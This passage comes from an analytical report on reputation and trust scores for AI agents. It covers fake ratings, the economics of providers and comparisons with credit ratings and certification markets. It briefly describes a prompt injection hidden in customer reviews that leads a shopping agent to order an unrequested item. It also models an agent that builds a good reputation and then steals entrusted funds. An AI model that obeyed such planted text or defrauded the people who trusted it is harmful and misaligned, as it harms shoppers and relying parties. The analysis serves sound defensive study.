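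Records with purported proof of payment are harder to interpret. Base has 770 of them, and 713 came from flagged reviewers. The proof matches a real payment on the blockchain for 669 of the 770, so at least 612 records both came from flagged reviewers and match a real payment. Operators may have paid themselves to make their reviews look genuine, or the method may have flagged some real customers. Nearly all the payments went through one shared escrow account, which makes it hard to tell who ultimately received the money.

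The method can also miss a careful operator who funds each account separately through one or more exchanges. The flagged percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and they are not a count of proven frauds. Most of the case against the registry's scores doesn't depend on these percentages, because the incompatible scales, the missing proof and the low cost of ratings would remain even if every flagged reviewer were innocent.

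None of this directly measures how well the scores track conduct. That would require comparing each agent's score with the quality of its work, which mostly happens outside the blockchain. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of agents rated on two blockchains. If scores reflected conduct, an agent that scored well on one should tend to score well on the other. For 159 agents on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For 28 agents on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Reviewers on each blockchain may have been rating different things, but a relying party can't learn much from a score that depends so heavily on which blockchain it comes from.

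### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes for each problem. The registry would give every label a unit and a range, and would hide agents that aren't running. It would limit each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). Scores would use a median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the extremes. Reviewers would have to point to a real payment or task, and might also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their feedback. The registry would also group accounts by funding source or verified identity, and limit each group's influence.

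A median, the middle value when all the ratings are in order, protects well against a single absurd rating but much less against a large number of plausible ones. If an agent has ten ratings of 80 and its owner adds ten of 100, the median and the average both rise to 90.

If reviews require proof of payment, an owner can still pay their own agent and get most of the money back, losing only the transaction fees and any cut the escrow service takes. Checking that the payment reached the agent being rated would stop reviewers from citing irrelevant payments, but owners could still buy from themselves.

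Limits for each person or company, instead of each account, address the problem most directly, but they require someone to know which accounts belong together. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an older result by John Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. A registry that anyone can join without identifying themselves lacks such an authority by design.

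The same paper cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, while some asymmetric ones can. Roughly, a symmetric function treats all reviewers alike, and an asymmetric one starts from particular participants that someone already trusts. The cloud provider could, for example, count only feedback from businesses it has dealt with and from others those businesses vouch for. This would be much harder to manipulate, but the agent would have a different score for each relying party, and a new relying party with few contacts would have little feedback to use.

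### When cashing in a reputation pays

Even if every rating is honest, a good score describes only past conduct. An agent, or whoever controls it, might behave well until customers trust it with a lot of money and then take the money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when this is profitable.

In the model, an agent's reputation consists of how good its ratings are and how much of a record supports them. Improving either brings in more business. In each period the agent chooses to work honestly or cheat. If it works honestly, it earns a fee and decides how much to spend on quality, with higher spending improving its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a share of the money customers have entrusted to it and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

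Suppose an agent handles $10,000 in each period. With the baseline percentages used by Gatta and colleagues, it earns a 6% fee, or $600, but could steal 70%, or $7,000. For simplicity, suppose also that its reputation hardly changes while it is honest, that quality costs nothing and that a new identity would attract almost no business. If the agent values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, an endless series of fees is worth $600 / (1 − 0.9) = $6,000. Stealing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent gains by stealing unless starting again costs more than that. If it values next period's dollar at 95 cents, the fees are worth $12,000 and it is better off staying honest.

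A better reputation can make an agent more likely to cheat, because although it has more to lose, it also has more to steal. Suppose starting again costs $500 and the agent values next period's dollar at 90 cents. When the agent handles $1,000 per period, it could steal $700 or keep fees worth $600, and the $100 difference doesn't cover the cost of starting again. At $10,000 per period, the difference is $1,000, which does cover it. The agent's score would have risen as it came to handle more money, so it would look safest to customers when cheating became profitable.

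Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat if

s > f / (1 − b),

where s is the share the agent can steal, f is its fee and b is what next period's dollar is worth today. In the example, 0.7 is greater than 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. With b at 0.95, the right-hand side becomes 1.2 and a better reputation encourages honesty. When reputations change quickly, the effect can go one way for some agents and the other way for others.

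A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating. If the agent would forfeit $2,000 by cheating, it would gain only $5,000. Tying up the deposit might cost it 3% per period, or $60, which reduces the value of its future fees to $5,400. Honesty is then worth $400 more than cheating. In the model, however, a larger deposit makes an honest agent spend less on quality, which hurts its customers. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can also increase a busy agent's temptation to cheat, although it never made an honest agent start cheating in the case that Gatta and colleagues solved exactly.

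The model has not yet been tested on data, and it assumes that whoever runs the agent cares only about money. It also leaves out fake ratings, which would make starting again easier. On Base, the owner of a new agent could buy a hundred ratings for about 27 cents. ERC-8004 identities are also tokens that people can sell, so a cheat might be able to buy an old reputation instead of building a new one.

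Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the underlying problem in 2001, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If people can change their names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* explains that others then have to distrust all newcomers, which is inefficient because honest newcomers suffer too. *Trusted Ticket Systems and Applications* proposes a way to charge for pseudonyms, which would discourage people from replacing them often, but honest newcomers would also have to pay.

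Under the scoring proposals, an owner may be able to escape an agent's bad score by registering it again. A new agent under AGTP-TRUST would usually start between 0.40 and 0.60, so the owner of an agent with a score of 0.25 could improve it this way. Starting newcomers at 0.10 would remove this incentive, but then a good new agent would struggle to find its first customers. In the Ericsson proposal, a new tool starts at 100 but must spend at least a week under observation. A tool that repeatedly loses all trust faces longer observation each time, if the network operator recognises it as the same tool. Recognition is probable where an operator has only a handful of known suppliers, but improbable in an open registry.

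Friedman and Resnick proposed a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace, and showed how to build one with standard cryptography. For agents, it would make more sense to give one to each deployer than to each agent, since a deployer can create many agents quickly. Relying parties could then see a deployer's bad record even when it sent them a new agent. Someone would still have to check who owns each company that applies, so that no deployer could get a second pseudonym through a phoenix company.

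## Whether relying parties will leave a provider whose scores are wrong

The October 2026 revision of Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft still calls a provider's secret formula its "competitive differentiator" and leaves relying parties to choose which providers to trust. That choice can keep scores accurate only if relying parties stop using providers whose scores are wrong.

### The case for relying on competition

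Pico (2026) argues in *Why Agent Trust Must Be Independent* that an outside score provider has an incentive to be accurate because "relying parties will switch providers if scores diverge from reality". Pico offers no evidence for this claim and was writing for AgentLair, a score provider.

A relying party loses money when a score is wrong in either direction, because it accepts bad orders or turns away good ones. It would therefore gain by switching providers, which should be easy if every provider publishes scores in the same format. A provider has little to sell except its credibility, so the threat of losing customers should be enough to keep it careful.

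Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, work out a mathematical version for credit ratings. A rater charges c for each rating, spends e to produce it properly, and values a dollar next period at b dollars today. A careful rater earns c − e on each rating in every period. A careless one saves the cost e, but it earns c only once, because everyone discovers the truth at the end of the period and stops buying. Being careful pays if

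(c − e) / (1 − b) > c, which simplifies to b × c > e.

Suppose a score sells for $10 and costs $6 to produce, and the provider values a dollar received next year at 90 cents today. Then b × c is 0.9 × $10 = $9, which is more than the $6 production cost, so the provider takes care.

This result assumes that the truth comes out after one period and that every customer then leaves. If it takes k periods to expose a careless provider, and only a fraction r of its customers leave, the condition becomes

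r × bᵏ × c > e.

If exposure takes two years and 70% of customers leave, the left-hand side is 0.7 × 0.81 × $10 = $5.67, so the provider would make more money by guessing. It would also guess if competition pushed the price down to $6.50, even if exposure were immediate and every customer left, because 0.9 × $6.50 is $5.85. Competition on price can therefore make scores less accurate. In one of Cole and Cooley's two cases, raters keep their prices well above cost because a lower price would remove their reason to be careful.

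For trust scores, the argument requires six things to be true of enough relying parties:

1. They bear the losses that inaccurate scores cause.
2. They notice when agents behave worse than their scores imply.
3. They trace the problem to the score.
4. They have an alternative they can afford.
5. They can tell an accurate provider from a lenient one.
6. Their departure reduces the provider's income.

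### When leaving is worth the cost

Suppose a relying party uses a provider's scores in N interactions a month and could avoid an average loss of a per interaction by using a better provider. If it plans T months ahead and switching costs K, it should leave when

N × a × T > K.

Only the loss that a business could avoid by switching counts. If bad agents cost a business $1.20 per interaction with its current provider and would cost $0.70 with the best alternative, including any difference in fees, then a is $0.50. The switching cost includes connecting to the new provider, choosing new thresholds and perhaps paying both providers for a while.

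For example, a business that has 1,000 interactions a month and an avoidable loss of $0.50 on each would save $500 a month by switching providers. If switching costs $4,000, it would pay for itself in 8 months. If the scores are just as inaccurate but other people bear 90% of the same total loss, the business would save only $50 a month and need 80 months to recover the cost, and almost no business plans that far ahead.

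The loss from a wrong score often falls on people other than the relying party. If a cloud provider accepts an order from a fraudulent agent, it may lose its fee, but the people whom the agent then defrauds using the service may lose much more. Some of these losses may reach the relying party and give it a reason to switch score providers, for example when a customer disputes a payment or takes their business elsewhere. But victims who were never its customers cannot put pressure on it by leaving.

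### Why rare failures stay hidden

Suppose a provider promises that at most 1% of orders from agents with a certain score will fail, but the real figure is 2%. The number of orders a relying party needs to tell the difference is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the promised failure rate and p₁ is the real one. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accusing a provider that kept its promise to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one that did not. (The formula uses the normal approximation and a one-sided test.) It gives about 790 orders. If the promised rate is 0.1% and the real one is 0.2%, it gives about 8,000.

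In both cases, the relying party expects about 8 failures and gets about 16. It needs roughly that many failures to be reasonably sure it hasn't just been unlucky, and rare failures take longer to accumulate.

Rare failures can cost a business as much as common ones but take longer to detect. An extra 1% of orders failing at $50 each costs an average of $0.50 per order, and so does an extra 0.1% failing at $500 each. A business with 1,000 orders a month could detect the more common failures within a month but would need 8 months to detect the rarer ones. By then it would have lost $4,000, as much as switching providers would cost. A business with 50 orders a month would need more than 13 years to detect the rarer failures.

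These examples also somewhat favour the switching argument, because they assume that failures are independent and come to light quickly. Copies of the same agent may all fail together, which would make a run of failures less informative. The examples also assume that the provider has promised a failure rate. AgentLair's example agent has a score of 41, based on more than 5,000 observations of its consistency, restraint and transparency, but a relying party cannot tell from that score how many of its next 1,000 orders to expect to fail.

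A business could leave after one bad month instead of waiting for statistical proof, but it would then leave accurate providers nearly as readily as inaccurate ones. For example, if it left whenever more than 10 of its 1,000 monthly orders failed, it would leave a provider with a true failure rate of exactly 1% after an average of two or three months.

Even with more orders, a relying party would still see outcomes only for the agents it accepts. If it refuses every agent with a score below 0.7, it never learns how many of them would have behaved well. A provider could lower everyone's score and appear more accurate, because only the safest agents would still get through. The relying party could test for this by accepting a few small orders from low-scoring agents at random, but it would suffer some extra losses.

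### Whether the score was at fault

Mehta, in *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns*, imagines an agent that has placed legitimate orders with 500 merchants. At the next merchant, an instruction planted among the customer reviews makes the agent order an item the shopper did not request. Mehta uses the example to argue that no single merchant sees enough to spot the change. Mehta works for Worldpay, a payments company that scores agents' behaviour.

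It also shows how hard it is to establish that a score was wrong. A high score was a reasonable forecast after 500 good orders, even though the next one went wrong. Cole and Cooley likewise treat a rating as sound if it was the best forecast from the information available at the time. A relying party therefore has to judge a provider by its scores for many agents. It also has to rule out its own mistakes, such as setting the threshold too low or using an out-of-date score.

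The relying party may not need to know the cause. It could sensibly switch if another provider's scores would have led to smaller losses on the same agents. However, this test requires paying for two sets of scores, and the number of orders needed to distinguish two similar providers may again be large.

### Telling accurate from lenient

When two providers disagree about an agent, that does not show which is wrong. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) summarises research by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon on ratings of companies' environmental and social records, which found that raters differ in what they cover, how they measure it and how they weight it. Two trust scores could differ for the same reasons, for instance if one provider mainly looks for fraud and the other for mistakes.

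Security scanners for agent skills provide some relevant evidence. A skill is a set of instructions that tells an agent how to do a task. People share skills through public registries, and scanners flag the ones that look suspicious. A scanner's verdict is simpler than a trust score and concerns a skill rather than an agent's conduct, but users have the same difficulty judging whether it is accurate.

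In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. Its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three covered. To see which scanner was right, two people with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts and decided which ones raised a concern that deserved human review.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills that it flagged | Share of other skills that it passed |
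|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61% | 81% |
| Static analysis (checks files without running them) | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% |

The figures cover 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The static scanner rarely raised a false alarm, which could make it look like the most accurate, but it missed nearly four fifths of the concerning skills. A user without the reviewers' judgements would have had no good way to find this out.

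Flag rates do not show which scanner is more accurate either. *Context Matters* (2026) found that three scanners on another registry, Skills.sh, flagged about 14%, 8% and 4% of the skills they examined. The scanner that flagged 14% may be more thorough than the one that flagged 4%, or it may raise more false alarms. The paper also found little agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills that all of them had covered.

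Comparisons are much easier when somebody already knows the right answers. *AgentTrap* (2026) ran five scanners on 91 skills known to be malicious and 50 known to be harmless. The scanners flagged between 0 and 80 of the malicious skills and between 0 and 7 of the harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged nothing. AgentTrap's own scanner did best, which is a reason to want an independent test, but differences this large would help a buyer choose.

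### Who pays for the score

If relying parties pay for scores, a provider loses a fee whenever one of them leaves. If deployers pay, the provider loses nothing directly when a relying party leaves, and it has a reason to keep deployers happy.

Cole and Cooley think that critics of credit ratings worry too much about this. They argue that a company pays for a rating only because investors believe it, so a rater that loses investors' trust will also lose the companies' business. Cooley was previously a consultant to Standard & Poor's Financial Services and a member of its board of managers, and the company has an interest in this conclusion. The logic is sound, but it depends on investors being able to tell which ratings to believe. In Cole and Cooley's model, the true quality of every rated company becomes public at the end of each period. Nothing comparable happens with agents, because most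 of their work is private.

The logic also fails if deployers need a score for reasons that don't depend on anyone believing it. Cole and Cooley themselves blame distorted credit ratings mainly on regulations that required investors to hold highly rated assets. Similarly, if a marketplace admitted only agents with a score of at least 0.7, deployers would want the easiest way to get 0.7, even if nobody believed the score.

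In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps a rater honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once rating them becomes its main business, the rater is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough, exploiting that reputation much as a highly rated agent can. By analogy, a company that only scores agents may be less reliable than one with another business to protect. A payment network has such a business, but it also earns money when purchases go through, which gives it a different reason to be lenient.

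Widespread use does not prove that scores are accurate. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows how companies might keep buying expensive, unreliable ratings because going without one looks bad. Sellers may also prefer some inaccuracy. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) models a market in which noisy certificates leave buyers with differing beliefs about two products, which can weaken price competition and raise the sellers' profits. If the same is true of AI agents, deployers will put little pressure on score providers to improve.

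### Shopping for a favourable score

A deployer that chooses its own score provider can look for a generous one. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes Lerner and Tirole's model of this, in which a company chooses among certifiers ranging from fully independent to fully on the company's side.

A deployer that shops among providers can mislead relying parties even if every provider is honest. Suppose each provider has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a bad agent a passing score, and their mistakes are independent. If the deployer tries three providers and shows only the best result, a bad agent has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of passing. With five providers, the chance is 67%. Each provider's error rate is still 20%, so a relying party that checked each provider separately would not discover the problem.

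Relying parties can partly defend themselves by treating a missing score as a bad sign. In Cole and Cooley's model, companies can hide unfavourable ratings, but investors know this and pay less for unrated companies. With agents, this works only if the relying party knows which score is missing. It could name the provider whose score it wants, or demand every score the deployer has obtained in the past year. A large retailer could insist on this, but a small shop might lose the order.

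*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar problems with audits of leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a body to supervise auditors. They also list others who could pay for audits, including insurers, customers in high-stakes industries, and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not recommend any one of them.

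### Lock-in and free riding

Switching score providers is easy if the score is a separate product in a standard format, but much harder if it is bundled with another service. Mehta notes that Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare each verify agents in their own way, and that verification under one scheme does not carry over to the others. These schemes mostly establish identity, but a trust score tied to one of them would not carry over either. A merchant that gets its scores from its payment company might have to change payment companies to get different ones, and it is unlikely to do that to save $500 a month.

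A relying party that changes provider can also lose access to an agent's history. Pico points out that the trust score in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses records held inside one organisation, so an agent with a score of 950 out of 1,000 at one company starts from zero at the next. A relying party that moved to a provider with no history for its regular agents would have to either refuse them or accept them without a useful score.

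The best provider may also be hard to replace because of its size. If Mehta is right that an agent's behaviour makes sense only when viewed across hundreds of merchants, the provider with the most merchants will have the best data. A new competitor would start with worse scores even if it had a better formula. In ERC-8004, by contrast, nobody owns the feedback, and Xiong and colleagues note that each relying party chooses how to combine it into a score. A relying party can easily leave a provider there, but the next provider has to use the same poor feedback.

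Relying parties also have an incentive to let others check a provider's scores. Suppose 200 businesses each lose $2,000 a year because of a provider's errors, and a proper investigation would cost $50,000. Together they lose $400,000 a year, so the investigation is worth paying for as a group, but not for any one business alone. Each would rather wait for somebody else to pay and then read the results. Cole and Cooley describe a similar problem with ratings. An investor who buys information about a company cannot easily resell it, because buyers can copy it and pass it on until nobody will pay.

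One large customer might find the investigation worthwhile, and its departure could warn everyone else. This is probably the strongest support for the switching argument. But it might keep its findings from its competitors, or stay and negotiate better service for itself, and then the other 199 businesses would learn nothing.

### Alternatives to switching

Using several providers makes shopping harder and lets a relying party compare their results. Hood's June 2026 draft recommended it as protection in case one provider is compromised. The relying party still needs a rule for combining the results, and its choice of rule can greatly affect what it rejects. On ClawHub, a user who rejected every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would reject 24,148 of the 61,990, compared with 446 if the user rejected only those flagged by all three.

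Agreement among providers does not prove that their scores are accurate either. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, the human reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) suggests that this can happen when scanners look for much the same things and so miss the same threats. A second provider is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence.

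Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with signed credentials, each covering a particular kind of work, such as translating legal documents. A relying party could then stop accepting credentials from one unreliable issuer without losing everything else it knew about the agent. It would also get information more relevant to what it needs to know. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly argues that a skill's trustworthiness depends on its purpose, the permissions it requests and the context in which an agent uses it.

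Businesses can detect rare failures sooner by pooling outcome data. A business with 400 orders a month would need 20 months to see the 8,000 orders in the earlier example, while 20 such businesses together would need one month. Pooling can also reveal scores that are too low, because some members will accept agents that others refuse. However, the members would have to agree on what counts as a failure, guard against false reports, share information with competitors and decide who holds the data. A payment company is well placed to collect the data, but if it also sells scores, it would be assessing its own scores.

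Providers could instead publish their error rates. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes SkillTrustBench, a public test for skill scanners with 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills. Its leaderboard reports how many dangerous skills a scanner catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. So far it compares versions of one scanner running on different language models, not rival providers. Such a test also goes out of date, and a provider can tune its product to do well on it. For trust scores, an independent body could regularly publish the share of agents in each score range that later failed. Relying parties would then have a promised rate to check and could see whether a provider was accurate without each investigating for itself.

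A provider could also guarantee its scores. If it promised a 1% failure rate and agreed to pay $50 for each failure above that, a true rate of 2% would cost it about $5,000 over 10,000 orders. This would give it a reason to be accurate even if no customer left. Providers may be reluctant to offer such a guarantee, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that credit rating agencies have avoided most liability by calling their ratings opinions. A guarantee that pays out only when agents do worse than promised would also encourage providers to score every agent too low, which relying parties would struggle to detect.

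Until scores improve, relying parties can limit how much depends on the scores. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer could lose by trusting it. Capping the size of each order would reduce the damage from a wrong score, including errors too rare for the relying party to notice.

Among these measures, only liability could make somebody pay for the losses that relying parties ignore. In the example where others bear 90% of the loss, the relying party stands to lose $50 a month and the others $450. If the provider had to compensate everyone harmed by its careless scores, it would be liable for the whole $500, but the people harmed would first have to find out that a score had played a part.

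## What older markets for ratings and certificates show

Trust scores for agents are too new for anyone to know whether providers of inaccurate scores lose customers. But companies have paid outsiders to vouch for bonds, factories and websites for decades, and in several of these markets somebody has checked whether the assurances were accurate.

| Market | Who pays | Who relies on the result | How errors came to light | What followed |
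|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The company that issues the bond | Investors and their regulators | Defaults, often years later | The largest agencies stayed dominant |
| Website privacy seals | The website | Its visitors | A researcher checked certified sites against automated tests | A US regulator acted in 2014 |
| Environmental audits in Gujarat, India | The factory | The pollution regulator | Engineers repeated the measurements | False readings fell sharply once someone else chose and paid the auditors |
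| Web certificates | The website | Its visitors, through their browsers | Public logs and incident reports | Browser makers stopped accepting the certificates |

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Until the early 1970s, credit rating agencies mostly charged the investors who used their ratings. Photocopying made this difficult because subscribers could pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid, so the agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Investors now read the ratings for free. An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating, but the issuer wants a high one because it makes borrowing cheaper.

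*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a ratings market with three conflicts of interest: an agency may understate risk to win business, an issuer can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

A simplified version of the agency's choice shows how the first conflict works. Suppose an agency earns a fee F by giving a bad bond a good rating. If the bond defaults, which happens with probability p, the agency loses future business worth R. Inflating the rating pays if

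F > p × R.

Suppose a rating agency would earn a $100,000 fee by inflating a rating but lose $2 million of future business if a default followed. With a 10% chance of default, the expected loss is $200,000, more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. In a boom, the chance might fall to 3% and the expected loss to $60,000, so the agency would inflate the rating. The full model also predicts that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions.

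In Bolton and colleagues' model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy, because the issuer can shop between them. They propose that issuers pay before learning their rating and that every rating be published.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two agencies that dominated the market. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how the two older agencies' ratings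 changed in industries where Fitch's share grew a lot and in those where it grew little.

The older agencies' ratings got worse on all three of their measures:

- **Level.** A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. With controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, it was about one in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.
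- **Agreement with bond prices.** Investors demand higher yields from riskier borrowers. When Fitch's share rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the relationship between ratings and yields weakened by about a third.
- **Prediction of defaults.** Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

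The change in the last figure is large. If 0.5% of investment-grade companies defaulted, almost 4% of speculative ones would default in the first case and about 1% in the second, so investors would learn much less from the rating about which companies to avoid.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that agencies rate carefully to protect their future profits, and competition weakens this incentive by reducing those profits. Ratings shopping is less likely because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every US corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays. Ratings also rose most for companies with a lot of debt, which suggests the agencies were giving issuers what they wanted.

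Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. They also found that accounting data predicted defaults as well as before in the industries with more competition, so defaults there had not become harder to foresee. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The effect may also depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

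So it is uncertain whether competition made credit ratings worse, but there is little here to suggest that it kept them accurate. Investors were also poorly placed to leave. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds refer to ratings from agencies that the US government recognises, and in 2008 three agencies had over 90% of the market. Many top-rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and the same three agencies still dominate. (Becker and Milbourn did not study these products, so their results say little about that crisis.)

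Some investors may not even want accurate ratings, because a downgrade reduces the value of bonds they already own. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". A marketplace that has admitted thousands of agents and earns a commission on their sales might similarly prefer a score provider that doesn't downgrade them.

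Trust scores have one clear advantage over credit ratings, because a bad order from an agent usually comes to light much sooner than the ten or twenty years that many bonds take to mature after agencies first rate them. However, failed orders are rarely public, unlike bond defaults. Becker and Milbourn note that studies of stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by their users, have found that competition helps. A trust score provider would be more like a stock analyst if relying parties paid it, and more like a credit rating agency if deployers did.

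### The websites that bought privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy practices. The websites paid for the seal, and visitors were supposed to feel safer handing over their personal details.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) tested whether websites with TRUSTe's seal were more trustworthy than those without it. He took about half a million websites that an internet provider's customers had visited and noted which had the seal. He then looked up each site in SiteAdvisor, a service that downloaded programs from websites to check for spyware and entered a new email address into their forms to see how much spam arrived. Around 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this test, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only commercial sites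 of similar complexity.

A visitor who preferred sites with the seal would therefore have been about twice as likely to land on a bad one. This could happen even if the seal made no site worse. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses could gain a lot. If the certifier does not check applicants carefully, the sites that most need to look honest will be the most eager to apply. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more strictly, did not show the same pattern.

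Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure exactly what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site had a privacy policy and claimed to follow it, and a policy can openly allow the site to share addresses with advertisers. But most visitors would not have known how little TRUSTe checked before granting its seal.

Visitors could freely ignore the TRUSTe seal, but this made little difference because hardly anyone could connect the spam in their inbox with a site they had visited weeks earlier, let alone with TRUSTe, which had certified the site. TRUSTe's income came from websites, which had no reason to leave as long as some visitors still found the seal reassuring.

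In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its checks. It is much easier to prove that a certifier skipped checks it had advertised than that its standards were too low. The company renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and continued to sell certifications.

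Where scoring is optional, trust scores could attract untrustworthy agents in the same way, because the owner of a fraudulent agent would value a score more than the owner of an agent that customers already trust. A relying party that accepts both scored and unscored agents can check for this as Edelman did, by comparing how often each group fails.

### Security certificates in 2026

Businesses still buy assurances about technology that few of their customers can check. In two recent US cases about security and reliability certificates, the certifier may have been entirely or almost entirely fictitious.

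Deepak Jain, the former head of the technology company AiNET, allegedly created an entity called UpTime Council that purported to inspect data centres. To win a $10.7 million contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he allegedly drafted letters in which it gave his own data centre the highest possible rating. Its name closely resembled that of the Uptime Institute, which does certify data centres. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) investigated, and a grand jury indicted Jain in 2024 for fraud and false statements. According to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*, the government alleged that UpTime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site. Jain agreed to pay $1.8 million in a settlement that, as Peoples Gazette reports, resolves the allegations without proving them.

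If the agency that regulates American financial markets could accept a letter from a certifier that did not exist, a small shop is unlikely to do better with a score provider it has never heard of. AGTP-TRUST requires a valid signature on a score, but UpTime Council could also have produced one, so protection depends mostly on deciding which providers to recognise.

The other case involves Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate compliance work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them, with "certification mills" then approving the reports (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Nobody has proved the accusations. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve had been valued at $300 million, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped it after the accusations.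 Infinity Compliance reports that Delve says it will stay in business and has offered its customers free re-audits and security tests.

If they are true, the incentives are familiar. A software company typically buys a security report, such as the SOC 2 report that accountants issue, because its customers require one before signing a contract. Those customers often only need to show that they asked for it. A fast, cheap report with no awkward findings then suits both the company and its customers, while the people whose data later leaks had no part in the arrangement.

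Accountants check each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, on how reviewers should treat SOC 2 work that falls short of its standards. A firm with such work is more likely to receive a poor review and to have to let an outsider examine its completed reports. The AICPA also plans to monitor reviews more closely at firms that do SOC 2 work. These measures can discipline an accounting firm that wants to keep its standing, but they would not have affected UpTime Council, which had no such standing.

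### Auditors who stopped working for the factory

Neither of these cases shows how common unfounded certificates are, because nobody repeated a large sample of the inspections. Researchers have repeated a large sample of inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included several commonly recommended safeguards. No auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, auditors needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify any who filed false reports.

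Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent engineers to repeat auditors' measurements at a sample of factories under this ordinary system. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors put 93% of factories within the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

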